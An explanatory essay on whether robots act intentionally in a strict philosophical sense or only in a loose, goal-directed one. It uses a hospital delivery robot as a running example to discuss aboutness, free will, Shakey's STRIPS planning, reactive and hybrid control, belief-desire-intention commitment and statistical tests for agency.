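# Whether robots act intentionally in a strict philosophical sense or only in a loose, goal-directed one

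## Two senses of "intentional" when we speak of robots

People who build or write about robots often describe what a robot does as intentional, but the word can mean two different things. Suppose a pharmacist loads a hospital delivery robot with medicines and enters a ward number. The robot computes a route over a stored map of the building and sets off. When someone pushes a trolley into the corridor, the robot's distance sensors register it, and the robot swerves, returns to its route and stops at the right door. A visitor watching this would probably say that the robot went round the trolley on purpose, to get to the ward.

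The visitor may mean that the robot swerved intentionally in the *strict sense*, as a nurse does when she walks round a trolley on purpose. The nurse has thoughts about the trolley and the ward, is set on getting to the ward, and has a reason for going there, which she could give if a colleague asked. Some philosophers would add that she goes of her own free will. To meet the same conditions, the robot must have states that are about something for the robot itself, act for reasons and, on some views, have free will. The visitor may instead mean only that the swerve was intentional in the *loose sense*, in which a robot's behaviour can be intentional without meeting any of these conditions.

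The loose sense has an operational and an ascriptive version. On the *operational version*, a robot behaves intentionally when its planning and reflexes work together to reach a goal someone set in advance. On the *ascriptive version*, it behaves intentionally when its behaviour is complex enough that an observer has to explain it by intentions. A robot can satisfy one version without the other. The delivery robot satisfies the operational version, yet the engineer who wrote its code can explain the swerve without mentioning an intention.

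An observer's impression can also be short-lived. *Attention as a Minimal Criterion* describes a robot, R1, whose behaviour seems intentional until more than one object is present. It then becomes clear that R1 only follows fixed stimulus-response rules. The paper proposes that a robot needs at least the capacity for attention: it must identify the relevant objects, select one, turn its sensors towards it and keep them there.

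### Aboutness, intention and consciousness

Part of the confusion arises because the adjective "intentional" belongs to two nouns, "intention" and "intentionality". *Intentionality* is the philosophical term for aboutness, the property a mental state or symbol has when it is about something. The belief that a corridor is empty, the hope that it will stay empty, and a sketch of it on a napkin all have this property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* traces the term to the Latin *tendere* and explains the picture behind it, of the mind as a bow whose arrows can point at different targets. The target need not exist, since people admire Sherlock Holmes. Franz Brentano, who brought the idea into modern philosophy in the 1870s, held that all mental states have aboutness and that nothing else does.

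An *intention*, more narrowly, is the state of being set on doing something. Every intention has aboutness, because it is about the thing to be done, but most states with aboutness are not intentions. For example, someone can believe that the corridor is empty without being set on doing anything. Their role in bringing about actions distinguishes intentions from these other states.

Even the everyday notion has three forms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes at the start. They are intention for the future (the nurse means to restock the ward tomorrow), the intention with which someone acts (she is walking to the pharmacy to restock the ward), and intentional action (she goes round the trolley intentionally). Talk about robots mostly concerns intentional action, but it easily shifts to the intention with which the robot acts, as when the visitor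 adds "to get to the ward".

The robot's map shows why the distinction matters. Engineers wrote the software so that a pattern in the robot's memory corresponds to the corridor. That pattern can be said to be about the corridor in the same way that a paper map is about a building. But a paper map is about the building for the people who draw and read it, whereas the strict sense requires states that are about something for the robot itself. Even if the robot had such states, that would not establish that it intends to reach the ward, because a ward number stored in a program may not amount to an intention.

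Consciousness is distinct from both aboutness and intention. In its most troublesome sense, a state is conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness and Intentionality* gives feeling pain and sensing colours as common examples. A nurse in dreamless sleep still believes that the pharmacy is on the ground floor and still intends to restock the ward tomorrow, though presumably neither state feels like anything to her at the time. Aboutness and intention therefore seem possible without consciousness, at least temporarily.

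Philosophers disagree about whether a robot could act intentionally in the strict sense without conscious experience. Pitt (2018), in *Consciousness and Intentionality*, describes philosophers who argue that aboutness is essentially a matter of experience, so that nobody can explain it in more basic terms without explaining consciousness in those terms too. If they are right, a robot that experiences nothing has no states that are about anything for itself, and so cannot act intentionally in the strict sense. Otherwise, its lack of experience does not by itself rule out such action. A related dispute concerns whether a machine can be a *moral agent*, a being whose actions others can judge right or wrong as its own. Sceptics often argue that it cannot because machines lack consciousness, while Semler (2025) argues that the core capacities for moral agency do not depend on consciousness.

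### Telerobots, autonomous robots and two kinds of autonomy

DeBaets (2014), in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, describes a robot as "a physically embodied, mobile computing system that interacts with its environment", a definition that does not mention a mind. The delivery robot fits this definition, but a chess program does not. A welding arm bolted to a factory floor is a doubtful case because of the word "mobile", although most people would call it a robot.

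In *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* (2006), the philosopher John Sullins distinguishes *telerobots*, which a person operates remotely and which make only minimal decisions, from *autonomous robots*, which use their own programming to make at least some of the major decisions about what they do. His examples of telerobots, as of 2006, include the Mars rovers, many deep-sea explorers and the Predator drone. His simplest example of an autonomous robot is a vacuum cleaner that works out its own path across a floor.

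The same robot can be remotely controlled at one time and autonomous at another, and Sullins allows for this when he requires that a robot not be "temporarily behaving" as a telerobot. If a hospital technician takes over the delivery robot with a joystick and steers it round the trolley, the technician certainly intends the swerve in the strict sense. Once the technician lets go, no human chooses the next swerve. The engineers chose the rules that produce it, perhaps years earlier, without thinking of this trolley. The puzzle of whose intention the swerve expresses, if any, arises only in this second case.

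In robotics, "autonomous" usually refers to *engineering autonomy*, which means operating without direct control by another agent. This requires so little that Sullins grants it to bacteria, ecosystems and computer viruses. He also thinks it comes in degrees, with a machine having more "effective autonomy" the more adept it is at achieving its goals and tasks.

Autonomy of the will is different from freedom from direct control, because it concerns whether a choice is really the chooser's own. Guards who march a prisoner across a yard control him directly, but his will may still be as free as anyone's. Nobody directly controls the delivery robot, but this has no bearing on whether its will is autonomous. Sullins does not claim that robots have radical autonomy, and says he seriously doubts that human beings have it.

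### Free will, as far as it bears on robots

*Determinism* is the thesis that everything that happens follows inevitably from the laws of nature and the state of the world in the distant past. *Incompatibilists* hold that if determinism is true, nobody has free will, while *compatibilists* hold that free will is consistent with determinism.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) sets out two arguments for incompatibilism. The first is that a person acts freely only if she could have done otherwise. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future, so she could not have done otherwise and does not act freely. The second is that a person acts freely only if she is the ultimate source of her actions, but in a deterministic world, conditions sufficient for those actions existed long before her birth.

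Compatibilists mostly challenge the demands that these arguments place on freedom. Thomas Hobbes held that a person is free when nothing stops her from doing what she wants, and people in a deterministic world often do what they want. His account is too simple as it stands, since someone who is hallucinating may do what she wants, unhindered, and hardly seems free.

Hobbes's successors also tried to keep the ability to do otherwise, by reading it as a conditional. They said that a person could have done otherwise if she would have done so had she wanted to. This reading fails in the case of a girl who is choosing between a blond puppy and a black one, and who is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. She picks up the black puppy. She would have picked up the blond one had she wanted to, but she could not have done so, because she could not have wanted to. Later compatibilists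 have offered other accounts, and some, following Harry Frankfurt, deny that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise.

If determinism is true of the whole world, an incompatibilist cannot use it to distinguish the delivery robot from the nurse. Given the same map, sensor readings, program and internal state, the robot will swerve the same way every time, unless its engineers have added something random. The incompatibilist concludes that the robot could not have done otherwise and so is not free, but she has to conclude the same about the nurse.

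A compatibilist cannot rule the robot out merely because a program fixes its moves, so she has to check whether it has whatever her own account of freedom requires. Hobbes's account requires a want, and it is far from obvious that a ward number in the robot's memory counts as one.

Writers on machine morality differ on how much freedom a moral agent needs. *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* holds that only a free agent can be a moral agent. DeBaets thinks that a moral agent, even a machine whose designers fixed many of its goals, does not need complete freedom, because circumstances and past actions limit everyone's freedom. These positions do not directly conflict, since an agent can be free without being completely free. DeBaets also requires that a moral action aim at the good (or fail to), so an action that merely happens to turn out well does not count.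 One can therefore require less than complete freedom and still require something like an intention.

### Where the distinction comes from

In a December 2006 paper in the *International Review of Information Ethics*, Sullins argues that a robot can be a moral agent without being a person. In his view, a robot is a moral agent if, from a reasonable *level of abstraction*, it is significantly autonomous, its behaviour is intentional, and it is in a position of responsibility. A level of abstraction is the set of observable features that someone chooses for describing a system, an idea Sullins takes from Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders.

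Under his question about intention, Sullins asks whether the robot's behaviour is so complex that an observer has to rely on *folk psychology*, the everyday practice of explaining behaviour by beliefs, desires and intentions. This is the ascriptive version of the loose sense. He adds the disclaimer that the robot's actions need not be "intentional in a philosophically rigorous way" or come from a will that is "free on all levels of abstraction".

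Sullins sets aside two separate conditions there. He remarks that nobody can prove intentionality in the strongest sense without argument in humans either. (He puts this discussion under the heading "Intentionality", but he discusses the intention to do good or harm and never separates that from aboutness.) The clause about the will goes back to an earlier passage, where he answers Selmer Bringsjord, who denies that robots can be moral agents because they only do what their programs make them do. Sullins replies that humans may lack robust free will too, so it is a poor condition to insist on.

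Sullins partly withdraws this concession in the sentence after the disclaimer. He still wants "a comparable level of personal intentionality and free will" among the agents at the level where they interact. A robot that looks after a patient would have to appear to match the patient in both respects at that level. He gives no way to measure whether they are comparable, so the judgment depends largely on which level someone picks.

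In a footnote to his discussion of autonomy, Sullins describes agency as self-motivated, goal-driven behaviour, so reaching goals belongs to his question about autonomy. The delivery robot would meet that requirement but probably not the one for intentionality, because we don't need to suppose that it means good or harm when it swerves round a trolley.

Sullins later revised the paper. The revised version cites work from 2009, but its disclaimer matches the original word for word and so dates from 2006. The sentence on engineering autonomy differs by a word or two. Sullins also added a reply to the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who had complained that the position "unnecessarily complicates" assigning responsibility for immoral actions. The revised version is probably the manuscript of *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* (2011), the reprint in the collection *Machine Ethics*, since their reference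 lists match.

The operational version comes from engineers, not from Sullins's paper. The words "deliberative" and "reactive", which roboticists use for planning and for reflex-like control, are absent from the 2006 text and appear in the revised version only in the title of a report by Arkin that Sullins cites. In *Biasing Behavioral Activation with Intent*, Ulam and Arkin wanted an entertainment robot to pursue deliberate goals while keeping the natural look that its lower-level reactive behaviours gave it, and they called this "intentional behavior". They used the goals to make some of those behaviours more active than others, without replacing the robot's existing mechanism for choosing among them.

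## How planning and reflex bring a robot to its goal

Whether a robot satisfies the operational version of the loose sense depends on how its control system combines planning with reflexes. For example, a nurse tells the hospital robot to take medicine from the pharmacy to room 12. Two corridors lead there, a short one to the east and a longer one to the west. The robot sets off down the east corridor, and a visitor steps into its path. A little further on, a parked bed blocks the whole corridor.

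The robot has perhaps a second to avoid the visitor, and a map won't help it do that. Roboticists usually handle the visitor with *reactive control*, which chooses actions directly from current sensor readings. The robot can't get past the bed by swerving, but the bed is stationary, so the robot has plenty of time to plan. Roboticists usually handle the bed with *deliberative control*, which chooses actions by planning over a model of the world.

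### Planning the route

The best-known early robot with deliberative control is Shakey, a wheeled vehicle with a television camera that the Stanford Research Institute developed between 1966 and 1972. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes its planning program, STRIPS, which receives a goal and a model of the world, both written as logical statements, and a description of every action the robot can perform. Each description states what must be true before the action (the precondition), what stops being true afterwards (the delete list) and what becomes true (the add list).

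In the hospital, one such action would be driving through a door from one place to another. Its preconditions are that the robot is in the first place and that an open door connects the two. The action deletes the statement that the robot is in the first place and adds the statement that it is in the second.

STRIPS works backwards from the goal, "the medicine is in room 12". It tries to prove this from the model and fails, because the medicine is still in the pharmacy. It then searches for an action whose add list would let the proof continue, and finds "put the medicine down in room 12". The precondition of that action, that the robot is in room 12 with the medicine aboard, becomes the new subgoal. The program repeats this process until it reaches a precondition that is already true, namely that the robot is in the pharmacy with the medicine aboard. It then applies the actions to the model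 one after another to check that they lead to the goal. The output is a list: drive into the east corridor, drive into room 12, put the medicine down.

The wheels have not turned yet. A separate program, PLANEX, carries out the plan, and it does not simply run down the list. For each remaining stretch of the plan it has a set of conditions under which that stretch would still lead to the goal. It tests these conditions from the goal end backwards and acts on the first set that holds. For the delivery, the tests would look like this:

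| What PLANEX tests, in this order | What happens if it is true |
|---|---|
| The medicine is in room 12 | The robot stops |
| The robot is in room 12 with the medicine aboard | It puts the medicine down |
| The robot is in the east corridor with the medicine aboard, and the door of room 12 is open | It drives into room 12 |
| The robot is in the pharmacy with the medicine aboard, and both doors on the route are open | It drives into the east corridor |
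| None of the above | STRIPS makes a new plan |

PLANEX runs the tests again after every action. If a nurse takes the medicine off the tray and carries it into room 12, the robot stops, provided its model is updated with the change. If someone pushes the robot back into the pharmacy, it drives out again. So the robot can skip or repeat steps without making a new plan, which gives its behaviour some of the persistence that people associate with acting on purpose.

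Shakey's designers also planned for blocked routes. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints their account of an experiment in which Shakey has to push a box in front of a particular door. While Shakey is on its way, the experimenters put another box in front of a doorway it is about to use. A vision routine detects that the path is blocked, calculates the obstacle's size and position, and adds it to the model as BOX3. The action "go to the door" can no longer continue, so control returns to PLANEX.

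PLANEX has a general version of the plan, with blanks in place of particular rooms and doors. It fills the blanks differently and sends Shakey round through another room. The hospital robot would deal with the parked bed in the same way: it would record that the east corridor is blocked and fill in the west corridor instead. (The account gives the results that the designers expected, before they ran the experiment, so it is evidence of how the system was meant to work rather than of how often it did.)

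Shakey's world was also easy to model. Its designers painted the boxes in uniform colours and chose floor tiles without visible markings, but the model for this experiment still started with 170 statements. A model of a hospital corridor at visiting time would need many more, and many of them would become false within a minute.

### Reacting to the visitor

In the 1980s some roboticists concluded that robots should do without such models. In 1986 Rodney Brooks proposed the *subsumption architecture*, in which layers of simple behaviours all run at once. Each layer connects sensors to motors, and higher layers can override lower ones. On the hospital robot, the bottom layer might turn the wheels away from anything nearby, and a layer above it might follow the wall. When the visitor steps out, the distance reading drops and the wheels turn, without anything in the robot having to represent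 a visitor.

Herbert, which Jonathan Connell built on this pattern at MIT, wandered around a department collecting soda cans. Its surroundings or its own state triggered each behaviour. Kopp and Gärdenfors, in *Attention as a Minimal Criterion of Intentionality in Robots*, point out that nobody had programmed it with a long sequence of steps. Herbert headed for the bin only once it had grasped a can, so the grasped can triggered a step that Shakey would have taken from a plan. To someone watching, Herbert seemed to have plans and a purpose.

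Herbert Simon's parable of the ant, which Billing uses in *Cognitive Perspectives on Robot Behavior*, explains how this can happen. An ant crossing a beach may be following simple rules even if its winding track suggests elaborate navigation, because the twists may come from the beach.

Herbert does not satisfy the operational version, because it has no planning for its reflexes to work with. It also has no obvious goal of its own. Kopp and Gärdenfors argue that in a system made only of stimulus-response pairs, a goal cannot appear on either side of a pair, because the stimulus is a perception and the response is a movement. They admit that the subsumption architecture is more advanced, since it allows internal links between the pairs, but they find no representation of a goal there either. Collecting cans was Connell's goal, and he arranged the behaviours so that they would usually achieve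 it.

It is less clear how much planning differs from reacting. Billing notes that one can turn a planner into a reactive controller by computing every possible plan beforehand and storing the right response to each situation in a table. A hospital robot with such a table would take the west corridor when it met the bed, just as a planning robot would, but it would do no planning during the delivery. The two would behave identically, yet only the planning robot would clearly satisfy the operational version. This suggests that the operational version is partly a claim about what happens inside a robot, and that watching the robot move is not enough to verify it.

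In practice, engineers can rarely write out such a table, and they divide the work between planning and reactive control according to which is easier to build. Planning used to be too slow for dodging people, but Billing says that faster computers had largely solved that problem by 2010. Designers still use reactive control for avoiding obstacles because avoidance is simple to program that way, while choosing a path on a known map is simpler to program as planning.

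### Joining the two

Most robots that meet the operational version have a *hybrid* architecture, which plans in one layer and reacts in another. In the hospital, the planning layer gives the reactive layer one step at a time, such as "drive to the end of the east corridor". When the visitor steps out, the reactive layer stops the wheels or steers round her. Once she has passed, the robot continues towards its goal. The planning layer need not do anything after a short interruption like this, because the same step is still in force.

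The bed is harder to deal with because the reactive layer can keep the robot from hitting it but cannot get the robot to room 12. Some part of the system has to detect that the step is failing and signal the planner. Billing reports a common criticism of hybrid designs, that the reactive layer often doesn't produce the kind of information the planner needs. A sensor reading of forty centimetres is enough for the reactive layer to turn the robot, but it doesn't establish that the east corridor is impassable, which is what the planner needs, since the visitor produced the same reading a moment earlier. Designers therefore tend to add separate perception for the planner, which brings back the old difficulty of recognising objects in messy data.

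A designer must also decide how firmly the plan should control the reflexes. According to Ulam and Arkin, the planning layer in most hybrid robots simply switches a behaviour on or off. That control was too coarse for QRIO, the small Sony humanoid they worked with.

QRIO already had a way of choosing what to do. Each behaviour has an activation level, which combines the robot's internal drives (for rest or interaction, say) with what its sensors pick up, and the behaviour with the highest level runs. Behaviours that do not need the same parts of the body can run together. Ulam and Arkin bias this competition through the *intentional bus*, a component that raises or lowers the level of whichever behaviour the plan calls for. The size of the bias is

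bias = *m* × (sum of all activation levels) / 100,

where *m* is the priority of the current step. If *m* is above 100, the bias is larger than all the levels put together, so the planned behaviour is certain to run. Between 0 and 100 the bias is only a nudge, and below 0 it holds the behaviour back.

Suppose the hospital robot works like this, and a visitor calls out to it. The activation level of greeting jumps to 80, while delivering stands at 5 and everything else adds up to 5, for a total of 90. With *m* at 75, the bias is 67.5, which raises delivering to 72.5. Greeting is still higher, so the robot stops to say hello. With *m* at 101, the bias is 90.9, which raises delivering to 95.9, so the robot drives on. Before the visitor called out, delivering would easily have been the highest at either setting.

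QRIO behaved similarly when Ulam and Arkin gave it a plan to find, approach and kick a pink ball. During the plan, an operator called to it and held up a green ball, which triggers its greeting. When every step was set to 101, the greeting's activation rose sharply, but the bus recalculated the bias and QRIO went on to kick the pink ball. When every step was set to 75, QRIO stopped, waved and sat down for a while, then got up and finished the plan. These demonstrations used one robot, so they show that the mechanism can work but give little evidence of how reliable it is.

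The second run is probably closer to how people pursue unimportant goals. It is a good example of planning and reflex working together, since QRIO gave way to the distraction but kept its plan. The design would need care in a hospital, though, because a planned behaviour with a priority of 101 overrides everything that competes with it for the wheels, including swerving to avoid a visitor. An engineer would have to keep the emergency stop out of that competition.

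Planned behavior can also become mostly reflexive over time. If QRIO fetches the newspaper every day, the reactive layer can learn the whole sequence, and the planning layer needs to send only one brief signal to start it. *Dynamical Intention* (2016) goes further by using a single set of intentions for both levels. Each intention has a continuously changing strength, which affects both quick reactions and the order of tasks. In a simulated office, a service robot built this way learned to perform almost as well as a rule-based planner while using only its reactive level.

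### Commitment to a goal

Shakey's plan and QRIO's priorities both keep a robot working toward its goal, but neither design includes a general account of when to keep a goal and when to drop it. *Belief-desire-intention* systems, which draw on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning, are meant to provide one. The robot stores its beliefs (how its model represents the world), its desires (the outcomes it could pursue) and its intentions (the outcomes it has committed to, with plans for reaching them). *Dynamical Intention* explains that desires may conflict with one another, while intentions control behavior and are not easily reconsidered.

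The program runs as a loop. On each pass it

1. reads the sensors and updates the beliefs;
2. works out which desires it could now pursue;
3. decides which of them to adopt as intentions, mostly by leaving existing intentions alone;
4. picks a plan for the current intention, often one that is only partly worked out;
5. performs the next step and starts again.

When the hospital robot reaches the bed, the first stage of the loop adds the belief that the east corridor is blocked. The third stage keeps the intention to deliver the medicine, because a blocked corridor is no reason to abandon a delivery. The fourth stage replaces the plan. If the robot also has a desire to recharge, the loop does not compare charging with delivering from scratch on every pass, because doing so would waste time and might make the robot turn back every few metres.

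Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque gave the best-known formal definition of this kind of commitment in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990). They start with a *persistent goal*. An agent has a persistent goal that something be true if

- it believes that the thing is not true now;
- it has chosen that the thing be true at some later time;
- it will not drop this choice until it believes either that the thing has come true or that it never will.

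To intend an action is to have a persistent goal of having done it while believing that one was about to do it. The belief condition excludes accidents, so a robot that rolls into room 12 because someone bumped it has not carried out an intention to go there.

An agent that drops a goal only when it believes the goal is achieved or impossible would be a fanatic. Cohen and Levesque saw this, so they also define a goal that is relative to a further condition, usually the reason for having the goal. The agent may drop such a goal once it believes that the condition no longer holds. The hospital robot should keep trying to deliver the medicine despite the visitor and the bed, until it believes that the medicine has arrived, that no route to room 12 will ever open, or that the nurse has cancelled the order.

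PLANEX meets part of this definition. It stops when the goal is true and triggers replanning when no part of the old plan applies, but it cannot check whether the reason for the goal still holds. QRIO's interrupted plan also fits the definition, because the robot sets its goal aside for a minute and then resumes it without ever having dropped it.

The definition shows that the structure of commitment can be stated precisely enough to program. It is sometimes taken to show more, that a program can have real intentions. But it is written in terms of belief and choice, and a programmer who labels a stored list "beliefs" has not shown that anything on the list is about a corridor for the robot itself. So a robot could behave exactly as the definition requires and still be intentional only in the loose sense.

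### Slow planners and fast controllers

Since 2025, several companies have built robots in which learned neural networks take over both planning and reflex. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, announced one such system, Helix, in February 2025. One network, trained on images and text from the internet, interprets the scene and the spoken instruction seven to nine times a second. A much smaller network moves the arms, hands and upper body 200 times a second. The fast network therefore issues between 22 and 29 commands for each update from the slow one, so it can adjust a grip while the slow network is still processing the last image.

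The division is familiar from hybrid robots, but the slow network in Helix passes on a string of numbers rather than a list of steps. The numbers acquired their meaning as the two networks were trained together. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from September 2025, is closer to Shakey in this respect. One model plans the task and gives each step in ordinary language to a second model, which turns it into movement. In one Google DeepMind demonstration, the robot had to sort rubbish according to local rules, and the planning model looked the rules up online before giving instructions. People can at least read these instructions to see what the robot is trying to do, although its movements may not follow from them.

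Figure's successor system, Helix 02, dates from January 2026. It adds a third network below the other two that runs 1,000 times a second and handles balance and whole-body movement. According to the company, a robot with this system unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in about four minutes without human help. That is a long sequence for a learned system to complete, but it is the developer's own demonstration, and one successful run is not enough to establish a success rate.

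Robots controlled by systems like Helix make it harder to say what a goal "set in advance" is. Shakey also took its tasks in English, by teletype, so the use of spoken instructions does not explain the difficulty. In Shakey, a program translated the sentence into a logical formula, which then served as the goal. Anyone could find the formula in the robot's memory, and PLANEX could test whether it was true. In systems like Helix, the instruction influences every movement, but there need not be a separate statement of what would count as success.

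In Figure's example, the robot was asked to pick up "the desert item" and reached for a toy cactus. The speaker had set the goal in one sense before the robot moved, but nobody had told the robot that the goal was the cactus. Its network identified the cactus as the goal based on its training. Similarly, a nurse who says "take this to room 12" has not said whether to leave the medicine on the table or bring it back if the room is empty.

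The operational version can accommodate this if "set in advance" means only that a person gave the instruction beforehand and that the result is judged by what people would ordinarily take the instruction to mean. Shakey met a stricter requirement. This weaker one places the goal partly in the speaker and the listeners, so inspecting the robot is no longer enough to confirm that it has the goal.

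### Where planning and reflex fail to meet

Each of these designs can fail in ways that make the robot's behaviour look much less purposeful. One common cause is an outdated plan. In *What do you really want to do?*, Gomez, Sridharan and Riley (2020) describe a robot that has to move two books from an office to a library and can carry only one at a time. After delivering the first book, it sees the second in another room on its way back to the office. A robot that only follows its plan will continue to the office to look for a book that isn't there. The hospital robot would make the same mistake if staff moved the patient to room 9 while the robot was in the lift.

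The robot built by Gomez and colleagues checks only the observations that bear on its current action and its goal because, they point out, checking every observation against the plan would take an impossible amount of computation in a complex setting. It plans in broad steps ("move to the library"), works out the details of each step only when it gets there, and feeds the results back into the broad plan. The robot keeps its unfulfilled intentions but drops the current plan as soon as it finds that the plan will not achieve the goal. In simulation and on two physical robots, this system was more reliable and more efficient than versions without the theory of intentions or without the selective attention to detail. The improvement is some evidence that a robot needs explicit commitments for practical reasons, and that they are more than a convenient way for engineers to describe it.

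Oscillation is the opposite problem, in which the robot responds so readily to its current situation that it never finishes anything. R1 was an arm above a conveyor belt, with one camera to find a toy brick and another to line up the gripper. When someone moved the brick, the arm followed it, which made it seem especially purposeful. It no longer seemed so when a second object appeared. Kopp and Gärdenfors found that with several bricks on the belt, the arm shifted at random from one to another and often grasped none of them. Each movement was a sensible response to some brick, but R1 had no mechanism for staying with the same one.

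A hospital robot could fail in the same way in front of the bed. Its avoidance behaviour would back it away, the plan would drive it forward again, and it would rock back and forth until the battery ran down. Such a robot lacks the commitment in Cohen and Levesque's definition of intention. Kopp and Gärdenfors say that their requirement that a robot keep its focus on a selected object fits the idea of intention as choice with commitment, although they think the logic in which Cohen and Levesque express it is unsuitable.

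Planning and reflex can also work together perfectly and still produce the wrong result. In Fikes and colleagues' worked example for STRIPS, the task is to fetch a box from the next room, but the goal formula requires only that some box be in room R1, so any box would do. With boxes, this is harmless and even useful. Fikes and colleagues imagine a robot pushing a box to a window so that it can climb up, and finding another box already there. PLANEX uses that box instead and continues.

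With medicine, the same flexibility is dangerous. If the formula requires only that some medicine be in room 12, yesterday's tablets on the bedside table satisfy it, and the robot can stop before it leaves the pharmacy. If the formula specifies the right packet but requires only that it be in the room, the robot can drop it on the floor just inside the door. Improving the plan or the reflexes would not help, because both worked as designed. The nurse would say the robot had not done what she asked. On the operational version, however, the robot behaved intentionally, because it reached a goal that someone had set in advance, and the mistake was in how that person wrote the goal down.

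## Testing whether behaviour is aimed at a goal

A hospital robot that drops the right packet on the floor just inside room 12 reaches the goal in its program but not the goal of the nurse who sent it. The goal in the program may not be the robot's own. Perhaps only the programmer had a goal, and observers read it into the robot's movements. The operational version of the loose sense doesn't settle this, but people who say a robot is trying to get to a room usually mean more than that its designer wanted it to get there.

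### Purpose as feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow proposed an account of purpose that does not mention minds. They called behaviour purposeful when one can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, such as contact with a target. The clearest cases work by *negative feedback*, in which the gap between the present state and the goal controls the next movement, so that the gap tends to shrink. Their example was a target-seeking torpedo. If the target ship turns, the torpedo detects the change in the ship's position and turns too. A torpedo without this mechanism may still hit the ship, but it cannot correct its course on the way.

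This account removes an old puzzle about how a future goal can affect what happens now. The torpedo steers using only its error signal, which exists in the present. The account also gives engineers a way to test whether a machine's behaviour is aimed at a goal, which is to push the machine off course and see whether it comes back.

The usual objection is that a thermostat would then have purposes. It compares the room's temperature with the setting on its dial, and turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. This is negative feedback, as in the torpedo. Yet most people would say that the householder, not the thermostat, wants the room at 20 degrees.

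One can accept this conclusion and say that the thermostat has a very simple purpose. That is consistent, but it doesn't help with the robot, because if feedback is enough for purpose, the definition cannot distinguish a machine's goals from its owner's. The alternative is to add a condition that thermostats don't meet.

Feedback may also be unnecessary. A robot can search a pharmacy shelf for a packet that someone has already taken away. The robot gets no signal from the missing packet, but if it is searching for anything, it is searching for that packet. This must be because something inside the robot specifies the packet.

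### Functions, goals and the blue-minimizing robot

The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi (2022) builds on this idea of an inner specification in *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, where he distinguishes a goal from a *function*. A function is an effect that reinforces or selects the behaviour that produces it, even though nothing in the system represents that effect. Tools also have functions, because people make them for a purpose. A goal, in his sense, is a result that the system represents and that regulates what it does. The system compares the goal with the world and looks for an action only if the two don't match.

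He also describes a middle case, the *anticipatory classifier*, in which a condition triggers an action together with an expectation of what will follow. The link grows stronger when the expectation comes true. An experienced driver brakes at a red light and expects the car to slow down, but she does not start from a wish to stop and then search for a way to do it. Stopping at the light was a real decision when she was learning to drive, and it becomes one again if an ambulance is sounding its siren behind her.

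By this standard, the formula that Shakey's programs tested against their model served as a goal, while collecting cans was only a function of Herbert. The thermostat is harder to classify because it compares its dial setting with the world, as a system does with a goal. Castelfranchi says that goals are *mentally* represented, which would exclude the thermostat, but one can apply that criterion only if one already knows which machines have minds.

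Castelfranchi thinks psychologists often mistakenly treat any clear purposefulness in human behaviour as an intention in the person's mind. The same mistake is easy to make with machines. In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, the blogger Yvain (2011) imagines a robot with a camera and a laser. It moves forward, sweeps the camera round, and fires at any part of the image whose blue value passes a threshold. Someone watching would conclude that its goal is to rid the world of blue things.

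In a room where a grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object, the robot would have to destroy the projector to reduce the amount of blue. Instead it fires its laser through the hologram, and does the same on every later visit. If someone fits it with a lens that inverts colours, it fires at yellow things and makes no attempt to remove the lens. Adding a module that understands holograms would not change its behaviour if the module had no control over the laser.

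One could try to keep attributing a goal to the robot by making the goal more complicated, for instance "minimise whatever looks blue through the present lens, except for holograms". Yvain compares this to overfitting a curve, because each exception only restates what the program does. In his view the robot only executes its program, and removing blue things was its builders' goal.

However, a robot that has a goal can still fail the hologram test if its model of the world is wrong. In a reply to Yvain, Wei Dai imagines a second robot that behaves in the same way as the first but chooses its actions by their consequences. It models the world as a grid of coloured cells, gives a low value to blue cells, and always predicts that shooting a cell will change its colour. This robot would also fire at the hologram, because its model is wrong and it cannot correct the model.

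### Agent or device

Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed a statistical test in *Agents and Devices* (2018). It compares two hypotheses about a system, that it is an agent pursuing some goal and that it is a mere device. As MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, summarise the method, the agent hypothesis covers many possible goals, with simpler ones more probable at the start. It also allows for mistakes by assuming that an agent usually takes the best action but sometimes acts at random. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that the system is an agent:

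P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) × P(agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) × P(agent) + P(behaviour | device) × P(device)]

A simplified case shows how much depends on the device hypothesis. Suppose a robot has to choose between two corridors on each trip, and only one of them, selected at random each time, is open. The robot takes the open corridor on all ten trips. An agent that wants to get through but acts at random a tenth of the time would choose correctly on 95% of trips, so it would produce this record with probability 0.95¹⁰, about 0.60. A device that picks a corridor by tossing a coin would produce it with probability 0.5¹⁰, about 0.001. If the two hypotheses start out equally probable, the robot is almost certainly an agent.

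But suppose the device follows the rule "turn towards whichever door the sensor registers as open". It would then produce the record with probability 1, which lowers the probability that the robot is an agent to about 37%. The agent hypothesis does better in a large building, where one goal can account for choices that would otherwise need a long list of rules. So this kind of test favours the agent hypothesis when a goal explains the behaviour more simply than rules do, which doesn't quite show that the robot has a goal.

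In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a test based on cause and effect. A system's *policy* is the rule that connects what it observes with what it does. Roughly, they count a system as an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

This gives a good answer to the thermostat objection. Suppose an electrician connects the thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets too cold, the thermostat will turn the cooling on and leave it on. Its actions have new effects but its policy is the same, so it is not an agent by this test. The householder would notice the change and act differently. Yvain's robot also fails the test, because it keeps firing at the hologram even though this no longer removes anything blue.

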